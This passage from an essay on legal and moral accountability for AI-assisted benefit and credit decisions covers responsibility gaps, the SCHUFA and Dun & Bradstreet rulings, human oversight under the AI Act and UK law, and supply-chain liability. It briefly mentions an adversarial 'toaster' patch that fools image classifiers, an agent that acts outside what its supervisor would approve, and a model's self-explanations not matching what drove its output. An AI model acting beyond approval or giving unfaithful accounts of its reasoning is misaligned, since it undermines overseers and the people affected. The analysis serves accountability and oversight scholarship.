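One reason to hold reviewers accountable is that they chose to delegate. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark, because he knew what he was relying on. A manager who hands work to a careless assistant answers for that choice too. But this reason only moves the epistemic condition back to the moment of delegation. We blame the manager because he knew, or should have found out, that the assistant was careless. And in the benefits office, management, not the caseworker, chose the product.

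People can also take responsibility voluntarily. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan has to pay if he defaults, even if she knew little about his finances. Her promise makes this fair as long as she was free to refuse and had some idea of the risk. But the caseworker took a job checking claims, perhaps years before the product arrived, and may lose that job if she refuses to sign. A vendor that advertises its product's accuracy and charges for the product is much more like the guarantor, even if its contract disclaims liability.

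Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that it requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The common justifications are that the party profits from a risky activity, can spread the cost, or can make the activity safer. The office and the vendor fit these descriptions far better than someone on a caseworker's salary who cannot change the threshold for a flag.

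The comparison with scientists and ministers therefore shows that people can sometimes fairly be held accountable for things they don't know at first hand. It is a much weaker reason to blame the caseworker, who can't choose the product, question it properly or reduce the number of flags. A tribunal can still fairly require her to explain what she saw and did, as Parliament can with a minister. If she honestly answers that she had 12 minutes and no access to the evidence, the tribunal has learned something about how the office works and has no good reason to treat her answer as a confession.

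### Whether software breaks the chain

Answering for fraud-detection software might be different from answering for staff, because a minister can't summon the software, demand an explanation from it or have it disciplined, as he can with an official.

Koskinen makes this argument about science, and it depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. You can rely on a thermometer, but it can't betray you as a colleague does if she fakes her data. Many philosophers who followed Hardwig think that scientific collaboration requires trust in the moral sense, because scientists must count on each other's honesty as well as their competence. Their view can accommodate instruments because somebody understands each instrument and takes responsibility for it. On their view, a biologist who can't explain how her microscope works is trusting the people who built it.

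Koskinen argues that there is no such person for many AI systems, because the computation is too fast and complex for any human to follow, including the developers. In one example, researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. Even after the discovery, it was not entirely clear why the patch worked.

Perhaps the scientist and the AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers accept this kind of combination only if the human can monitor the instrument, which rules out a system that nobody can follow. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but Koskinen thinks his version no longer fits the account of trust that collaboration depends on. A caseworker who offered to answer for herself and the product together would face the same difficulty, since her colleagues would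 have no better reason to trust the product than before.

Ferreira agrees that we can't discuss reasons with an opaque algorithm as we can with a person, but considers this an extreme case of a familiar problem. A private company's managers may be almost as hard to scrutinise, and a patient would need years of medical training to check a specialist's advice. People also chose the algorithm's training data, goal and role, and Ferreira holds that both its authors and its clients can answer for those decisions.

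But Ferreira assumes that the process works, and in the benefits office that is often in dispute. The patient's case also differs because another specialist can check her specialist's reasoning, even though she may never do so herself, and that possibility gives her some protection.

Still, Koskinen's requirement that somebody fully understand the instrument seems too strict. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and nobody can yet fully explain how they work. An anaesthetist can answer for using one because trials and long experience have shown what it does and when it becomes dangerous. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend using opaque computer simulations on similar grounds, citing methods of testing, a record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen objects that these grounds give scientists a reason to rely on a simulation but don't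 identify a person they can trust.

Reliance may be enough for the benefits office if somebody is accountable for the testing. The experienced investigator who reviews 50 random flags a month has to sample honestly, investigate properly and report what she finds, but she doesn't need to understand the model. If she fails to do these things, a tribunal can question her and the office can dismiss her. Her tests would not catch everything, since nobody would have thought to test for the toaster patch. But an office that can't question its product after a mistake has more reason to test it beforehand.

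### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that if nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe how the dispute has developed since. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 with "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", which emphasises corrective responsibility, a forward-looking kind that concerns what people should do about a harm. Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether gaps are a problem, since existing institutions may absorb the remaining uncertainty.

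Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what is missing. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but can find no suitable target. A case can have some of these gaps without the others.

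The benefits office asked for three scanned documents, but the vendor had tested its product with one, and this caused false mismatches. If an honest inquiry found that the office, the vendor and the developer had all taken reasonable care, nobody would be culpable, and the result would be the responsibility gap Matthias describes. The office could still explain publicly what had happened, compensate the claimants and from then on test the product on the claims it receives. Those steps would meet most of the demands of corrective responsibility.

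But the families who had gone without rent money might not be satisfied. If they wanted somebody to punish, they might choose the caseworker because she had signed every letter, and she could become a moral crumple zone. This is a problem for the view that existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty, because those institutions might absorb it by blaming the wrong person. Denying that a gap exists could even encourage this, if a tribunal concluded from the denial that it had to find someone at fault.

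### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that no fair division of responsibility is possible beyond a certain point, which they call the "Accountability Horizon". This point is a number that depends on how people and AI agents are connected. "Threshold" is a less confusing name for it, because Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability horizon" for something unrelated, the point beyond which an actor cannot see along its supply chain.

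In their model, people and AI agents influence each other through a network. The autonomy that matters is the product of two fractions: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Everyone in the network, including the AI agents, can receive a share of the responsibility for an outcome. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

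1. Attributability: only those whose actions affect the outcome receive a share.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share is more than trivial.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The difficulty arises in feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of a loop respond to each other, so by attributability only those members can have a share. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member's foresight can exceed 1 − A, where A is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. If the loop has n members, their shares total at most n × (1 − A). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

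Suppose the benefits office uses an agent that suspends payments on its own and immediately adapts to the caseworker's corrections. The loop has two members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the agent acts outside what the caseworker would approve 80% of the time and its beliefs are 70% independent of hers, its autonomy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above the threshold. The two members' shares of responsibility can then total at most 2 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.88, so at least 12% of the responsibility falls to nobody.

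These figures are necessarily extreme, because an agent exceeds even the lowest threshold only if it acts outside what its supervisor would approve more than half the time. A sensible office would have switched it off long before then. The ordinary fraud product is exempt because information flows only from the product to the caseworker.

None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three worked examples crosses the threshold either. A hospital system has an autonomy of 0.175 and a group of trading agents has 0.621, both below a threshold of 0.667. The third example, a system that helps elected officials, has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.700 to leave 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated networks, but they acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

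Real institutions often violate the axioms even when no AI is involved. An inquiry can conclude that nobody was at fault, so the shares add up to 0. When two companies together cause a harm that can't be divided, a court may hold each liable for all of it, so the shares add up to 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this practice, known as joint and several liability, in defence of completeness, but it doesn't fit their requirement that the shares add up to exactly 1.

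The foreseeability axiom is stranger. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on his way home, and he does. The axiom limits his share of the responsibility to 0.1%, so completeness fails even without an AI agent or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is false for most rare accidents. In ordinary moral judgement, a person who could foresee a small risk of death and had no good reason to take it can be entirely to blame.

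The model also assigns too large a share to software. The loop in the hospital example contains one physician and two AI systems. The physician's share can be at most 82.5%, so at least 17.5% has to go to systems that can't explain themselves to a tribunal or pay compensation. The developer who trained those systems and the hospital that connected them get no share unless they are members of the loop.

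Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if a group can answer for what its members did together. The law already lets companies and public bodies do this, so an office can't use the theorem as an excuse for saying that nobody is accountable. Their advice about feedback is more useful. If an agent adapts to the caseworker's corrections as she makes them, what she has learned about it may soon be wrong. An office that expects her to answer for its decisions should keep the agent fixed while she reviews the agent's work, and have someone test each new version before she has to take responsibility for it.

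## How the law can move accountability

An office may never test a new version of its software before its caseworkers have to answer for it, unless a law or a contract requires the test. Lawmakers and courts can reduce the mismatch in three broad ways. They can hold whoever did the epistemic work accountable for it, give reviewers the means to do the checks they are already accountable for, or make the companies in the supply chain share the liability.

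### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. It assumes that each person will behave like others with similar characteristics. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court documents as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong.

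According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to say what went into the score or how much each factor counted, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice treated this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation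 can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and the organisation must then provide safeguards.

According to Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but said that it made no decision itself, while an employee at the bank made the final one. If SCHUFA was right, Article 22's ban might have applied to nobody. Noguera adds that companies had generally believed a final human step kept them outside Article 22.

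The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score. It also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 binds the company that produced it.

The Court gave a reason very close to the argument against separating accountability from knowledge. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. They could ask the lender, but a lender usually cannot explain a score it did not make. The lender would be accountable, while the knowledge needed to explain the score stayed with SCHUFA. The Court closed this gap by making SCHUFA accountable for its own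 work.

The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. That depended on whether a German statute authorised the scoring, which the Wiesbaden court still had to decide. That court had serious doubts, because the statute regulated how companies used scores but not how SCHUFA produced them.

### From credit scores to AI vendors

The test depends on what SCHUFA's customer does with the score. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog that the same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but not at one that weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Genicot suggests that the EU could treat every credit score as a decision. American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores to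 consumers, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores.

In the benefits office, the caseworker signed suspensions for 196 of the 200 claims that the product flagged, which looks very much like "almost all cases". For this test, a court may not need to know how carefully she reviewed them. If a flag nearly always settles the outcome, the claimant needs to know what produced the flag, however careful the caseworker was. In the invented week when she reversed 80 flags, the office followed the product only 60% of the time, so the vendor could more plausibly say that the office had made the decisions.

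The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect. SCHUFA chose what to score and how, which made it a controller under data protection law. A fraud-software vendor may be only a processor that follows the office's instructions. In that case, the office answers for the flag as well as the suspension, and if it can't explain the flag, it has to get an explanation from the vendor. The Court was also worried about a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved, so its reasoning may not extend to a score that an organisation produces for its own use.

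The developer is less likely to meet the test. If its model only reads the address on a tenancy agreement, the developer has not assessed the claimant. The answer might be different if the vendor sent the whole file to the model and asked whether the claim looked fraudulent.

A vendor might try to escape the test by telling customers to treat a flag as one factor among several. That would be an improvement if customers followed the advice. But if they kept suspending payments in almost all cases, the advice should make little difference, because the Court looked at what lenders did with the scores, not at how SCHUFA described its role.

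The office remains accountable even when the vendor is held accountable too. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and that it had simply not understood the model very well. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that chooses to use such a system takes responsibility for its output.

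### What an explanation has to contain

The SCHUFA judgment established whom people can ask for an explanation but left open how much they can expect to learn. In February 2025 the Court of Justice dealt with that question in a case about a customer, CK. An Austrian phone company had refused her a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it.

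CK learned little from Dun & Bradstreet, according to the judgment published by the legal database BAILII. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly, but the enforcement authority decided that no further information was necessary. CK went back to court, where an expert recommended that the company disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given each factor and a year of comparable scores so that she could check them.

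The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Giving them a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The company might instead tell someone how different data would have changed the result. It cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that the system is complicated.

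Companies can no longer automatically withhold information because it contains a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

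A useful explanation for the benefits office might be that the product would not have flagged a claimant if he had not shared an address with his sister. A conventional scoring program can produce such statements fairly easily. With a language model, the vendor would have to change the address, rerun the claim several times because the answers can vary, and see whether the flag disappeared. Asking the model why it flagged him would take much less work, but its account may not show what influenced the result, as the experiments with company filings suggest. A fluent answer would satisfy the Court's test only if it described what the system actually did.

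These rights apply only to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If the caseworker's review is genuine and the flag does not largely determine the result, the claimant may have no right under this provision to learn how the product works. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will partly fill that gap by entitling people to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions, even if a person made the final decision. But they must ask the deployer, which may know no more than the lender did in the SCHUFA case.

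### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act is meant mainly to strengthen the reviewer. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. A product that flags claims for suspension would very likely count as high-risk. A system that does only a preparatory task can be exempt, and the vendor could argue that its product qualifies, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

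Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to help people remain aware of it.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. The benefits office would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system performs. Reed and colleagues read most of these as duties to take care rather than to achieve a result, but they consider the duty to suspend the system absolute once the office has reason to think the system may pose a risk.

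In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) argues that Articles 14 and 26 have to work together, because oversight requires a system that people can stop and whose problems they can detect, as well as an overseer able to do both. He concedes that nobody will know how the two articles fit together until authorities and courts apply them. Some scholars instead read Article 14 as a duty on the provider alone.

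His reading seems right, but the duties could still leave a gap between them. The vendor could provide a detailed evidence screen, and the office could appoint a well-trained caseworker with authority to reverse flags. Both might appear to comply even if she had only 12 minutes for each file. "Support" in Article 26 may well cover time, but the Act does not specify how much is enough. Awareness of automation bias isn't much of a remedy either, since AI errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically.

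Constantino illustrates the value of oversight with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare payments with annual tax records to detect overpayments. It miscalculated debts and left people to prove that they owed nothing. He thinks proper human oversight might have prevented the harm. That depends on whether the overseer had the authority to challenge the scheme's method. The method itself was wrong, so someone who checked only whether the scheme had followed it would have approved the debts.

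These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits and credit. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. An office that buys a fraud product before these duties apply can write the same requirements into its contract.

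### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the version in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make such decisions in most circumstances, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about a claimant's health. Organisations must tell the people affected about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

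What counts as meaningful therefore matters a great deal. Draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists five things to look for. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the list, and the caseworker in the original week would do unevenly:

| What the reviewer should do or have | The caseworker |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when she can still affect it | She sees each flag before the payment stops |
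| Be able to influence the outcome | She can refuse to sign |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | She has both on paper, though reversing a flag may take longer and expose her to blame |
| Understand the system's logic, limitations and risks | She can't if the vendor has not disclosed the problem with shared addresses |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | She can do this only for files she has time to investigate |

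The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision. The caseworker can meet them only for the 40 or so flags a week that she has time to investigate properly. The other 160 suspensions would be solely automated despite her signature, and the office would owe those claimants the safeguards. The office may not know which 160 these are, so it would be wise to provide the safeguards to everyone.

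The ICO says spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement, because some people's decisions will go unchecked. The investigator's monthly sample might reduce errors more than the caseworker does, but it could not add meaningful human involvement to the decisions outside the sample. An office that wanted only to satisfy the legal test might drop the investigator and pay for a quick look at every file instead. The ICO does not recommend this, and it would be safer to keep the investigator and treat most of the suspensions as automated.

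The greater danger is that a token review keeps the rules from applying to a decision. The office is the first to classify its own decisions, and if it counts the caseworker's signature as meaningful involvement, it will not tell claimants that software decided their case or offer them the safeguards. A claimant who suspects that software decided his case has to challenge the classification without seeing how long the caseworker spent on his file. He can still appeal the suspension in the ordinary way, but may not know to ask about the software.

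An office that let an agent suspend payments with no reviewer could hardly make this claim, so its claimants would be entitled to the safeguards. Claimants whose suspensions were signed by a token reviewer might never receive them. A token reviewer can therefore leave claimants worse off than no reviewer would, setting aside how many errors she catches.

In 2019, the ICO warned that a decision might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate a genuine assessment, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition protects a careful caseworker who routinely agrees with a system because it is very good. Catching planted errors would be one way for her to demonstrate her assessment. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still reports "inconsistent implementation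 of meaningful human involvement".

The guidance does not yet appear to be final. The ICO published the draft in March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026) records that the consultation closed on 29 May. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow. Ministers can also change the test. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, which contains a parallel version for police and other law enforcement bodies, lets them specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to raise the standard or accept something close to rubber-stamping.

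AI agents make the definition easier to apply but the duties harder to carry out. The ICO has suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). A claimant could then complain to the owner, who would need to understand the agent to be much help.

### What the law uses reviewers for

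Laws that require human oversight differ in the role they give the overseer. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* distinguishes between overseers who are final decision-makers, system operators and "supply chain inputs". The British test seems to require a final decision-maker, while Article 14 describes someone closer to an operator, who watches a system and can stop it. A supply chain input might be a contractor whom the vendor pays to review flags before they reach the office. The office would then be buying human review as part of the product, without dealing with the reviewer directly.

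Goldenfein argues that organisations use oversight to manage competing aims, including compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. This would explain why legislators keep requiring oversight even though, in his view, studies consistently find that it does not improve performance. That claim about performance is a little too strong, since people with AI often outperform people working alone. But his account fits the token reviewer, whose signature can be useful to the office even if it doesn't help the claimant.

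### Sharing liability along the chain

Strengthening the reviewer does not help much if the knowledge she needs is at another company. Article 25 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In the benefits example, the developer would owe this to the vendor. The vendor must in turn give the office instructions that cover the product's accuracy and known limitations, including a tendency to flag people who share an address.

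Article 25 also makes an organisation the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. If a supervisor in the benefits office skips the fraud product and asks a general-purpose assistant to pick out claims to suspend, the office may become the provider without realising it. Holding the office responsible is reasonable in principle because it chose the new purpose, but it knows far less about the model than the company that trained it.

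The original supplier normally has to help the new provider with information and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to forbid sensitive uses in their terms, even if they suspect that customers will ignore the ban. Developers of general-purpose models must separately give documentation to companies that build on them. Reed and colleagues point out that this documentation is generic, so a developer can describe known biases without predicting how they will affect a bank in Frankfurt or London.

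Regulators enforce the duties in Article 25, but victims get compensation mainly through other laws. One of these, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, including AI and programs used over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

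Under the directive, the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

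When a defective component makes a whole product defective, the directive also lets the victim sue the makers of both for the full amount. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong insulin dose and a doctor fails to notice, her failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The doctor may still be liable for her own negligence, but the patient's lawyer has less reason to treat her as the easiest person to sue. The British clinicians who fear becoming liability sinks will not benefit, because the directive does not apply in Britain.

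The benefits claimant would gain much less, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss such as lost rent money. It also does not cover discrimination or a wrongly refused loan, which are among the harms that AI decisions about people are most likely to cause.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered more kinds of loss. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

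People in the caseworker's position lost less from the withdrawal than it might seem. The proposal's explanatory text excluded harm from human decisions in which the AI system had only provided advice, on the assumption that such harm was no harder to trace than if AI had played no part. That assumption conflicts with the argument against the mismatch, because a victim can trace a suspension to the caseworker's signature but can't learn from it why the product flagged him.

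### Bringing suppliers within regulation

Reed and colleagues rely on the duties that regulators place on organisations rather than on compensation. One proposal uses contracts. British financial firms that outsource important work must already ensure that the supplier reports developments likely to affect its performance, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers. A similar rule could forbid benefits offices from buying a product unless the vendor reported model updates and known faults.

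A small office could never negotiate such terms with a large developer, but a rule covering every office would make it expensive for the developer to refuse. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist when the product is an agent, because the main risk with an agent is that it will do something nobody predicted.

Regulators could instead supervise suppliers directly. Since 2025, Britain's Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated companies must assess their resilience every year, take part in incident exercises and submit to an annual review. Reed and colleagues think all the major developers of foundation models may become candidates. But the scheme is designed to protect financial stability, so a developer could meet the requirements while its model produced wrong assessments of individual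 borrowers.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge other problems with direct supervision. Foreign governments may object when another country regulates their companies, and a developer could face dozens of overlapping or contradictory regimes. Regulators may also lack the necessary expertise, so Reed and colleagues suggest making the large AI providers analyse the risks themselves. This would partly recreate the mismatch inside the regulator, which would answer to the public for supervision while relying on analysis from the companies it supervised. The regulator would need its own staff to test at least some of that analysis.

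They also propose judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. British law on self-driving vehicles already takes a similar approach, using a "careful and competent" driver as the benchmark. The choice of human matters in the benefits office too, because a product might easily match a caseworker who has 12 minutes and still do much worse than an investigator who has an afternoon.

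### Cost, innovation and causation

Some of the cost of AI faults already exists, and liability only changes who pays it. This partly answers the usual objection that these measures will make AI more expensive and slow its adoption. In the earlier example, a fault in the developer's model caused £60,000 in losses, but contractual caps limited the developer's payment to £5,000. If fixing the fault would have cost £10,000, the developer would have saved £5,000 by leaving it alone, while everyone together would have been £50,000 worse off. Liability for more than £10,000 of the losses would have given the developer a financial reason to fix the fault.

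Liability also adds costs, such as insurance, lawyers and paperwork. Large developers can absorb these more easily than small vendors, so strict rules might leave offices with fewer suppliers and concentrate the supply chain further. They could also discourage useful products. Reed and colleagues note that society might accept a diagnostic system slightly less accurate than a specialist if specialists are scarce and the alternative is a much longer wait. A patient who receives a wrong diagnosis can sue the manufacturer, but one who suffers because the hospital never bought the system usually has nobody to sue. The objection is therefore stronger for software that relieves a shortage than for software that mainly saves an office money.

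Causation is a harder problem. Most of the extra false mismatches from scanned documents, for instance, would not have occurred without the combination of the developer's model, the vendor's product and the office's request for three documents. If each company is liable for the full amount, the claimant does not have to work out each one's share of the blame, but the companies still have to split the damages among themselves. Full liability may also be unfair to a developer that accurately advertised how often its model misreads addresses, since such a model is not obviously defective.

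Records would resolve some of these disputes, but organisations may have reasons not to keep them. Reed and colleagues warn that an organisation that monitors its systems closely produces evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors them can plead ignorance. A log showing that the caseworker spent 40 seconds on a file, for example, could help a claimant win. The Product Liability Directive partly corrects this incentive by having courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The same principle could apply to offices, so that a missing review log would count as evidence that nobody had properly reviewed the decision.

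### One suspension, three strategies

Suppose the product flags a man who moved in with his sister in March. The vendor knows that shared addresses cause false flags but has not told the office. The caseworker signs after 12 minutes, and the man's rent money stops. To compare the strategies, suppose also that the office is in an EU country and all the AI Act's duties are in force.

If accountability follows the work, the man can argue that the office draws so strongly on the flags that each flag is an automated decision. If he succeeds, whoever controls the scoring must explain it. He learns that the product would not have flagged him if he had lived alone, shows a tribunal his new tenancy agreement and gets his money back. This also helps the caseworker, because the tribunal can see that the mistake began with the product. If the flag broke the rules on automated decisions, the man can also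 seek compensation for financial loss under the GDPR. But all this happens after the payment has stopped, and he has to know that he can ask.

Strengthening human review could prevent the suspension. If the office hired four more caseworkers, each flag could get an hour, and a caseworker might ring the man and hear about his sister. At £40,000 each, they would cost £160,000 a year. If 10 of the 200 flags each week were wrong and the original caseworker caught 4, the other 6 would lead to 300 wrongful suspensions in a 50-week year. If the larger team caught them all, preventing each one would cost about £533, which seems modest compared with several weeks' lost rent or an eviction. A training course would cost less, but with 200 flags a week the original caseworker would be little better able to check them.

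Sharing liability affects the man mostly through the vendor. Because the vendor must disclose known limitations, the office should learn about the shared addresses before it switches the product on, and it could then tell the vendor to remove that signal. If the vendor doesn't disclose the limitation, a regulator can penalise it. The man can't recover his lost rent under the Product Liability Directive, though he might have a claim if the eviction made him clinically depressed and he could link his illness to a defect in the product. The office would still have to repay his benefit, and the cap in its contract with the vendor would determine whether it could recover the money.
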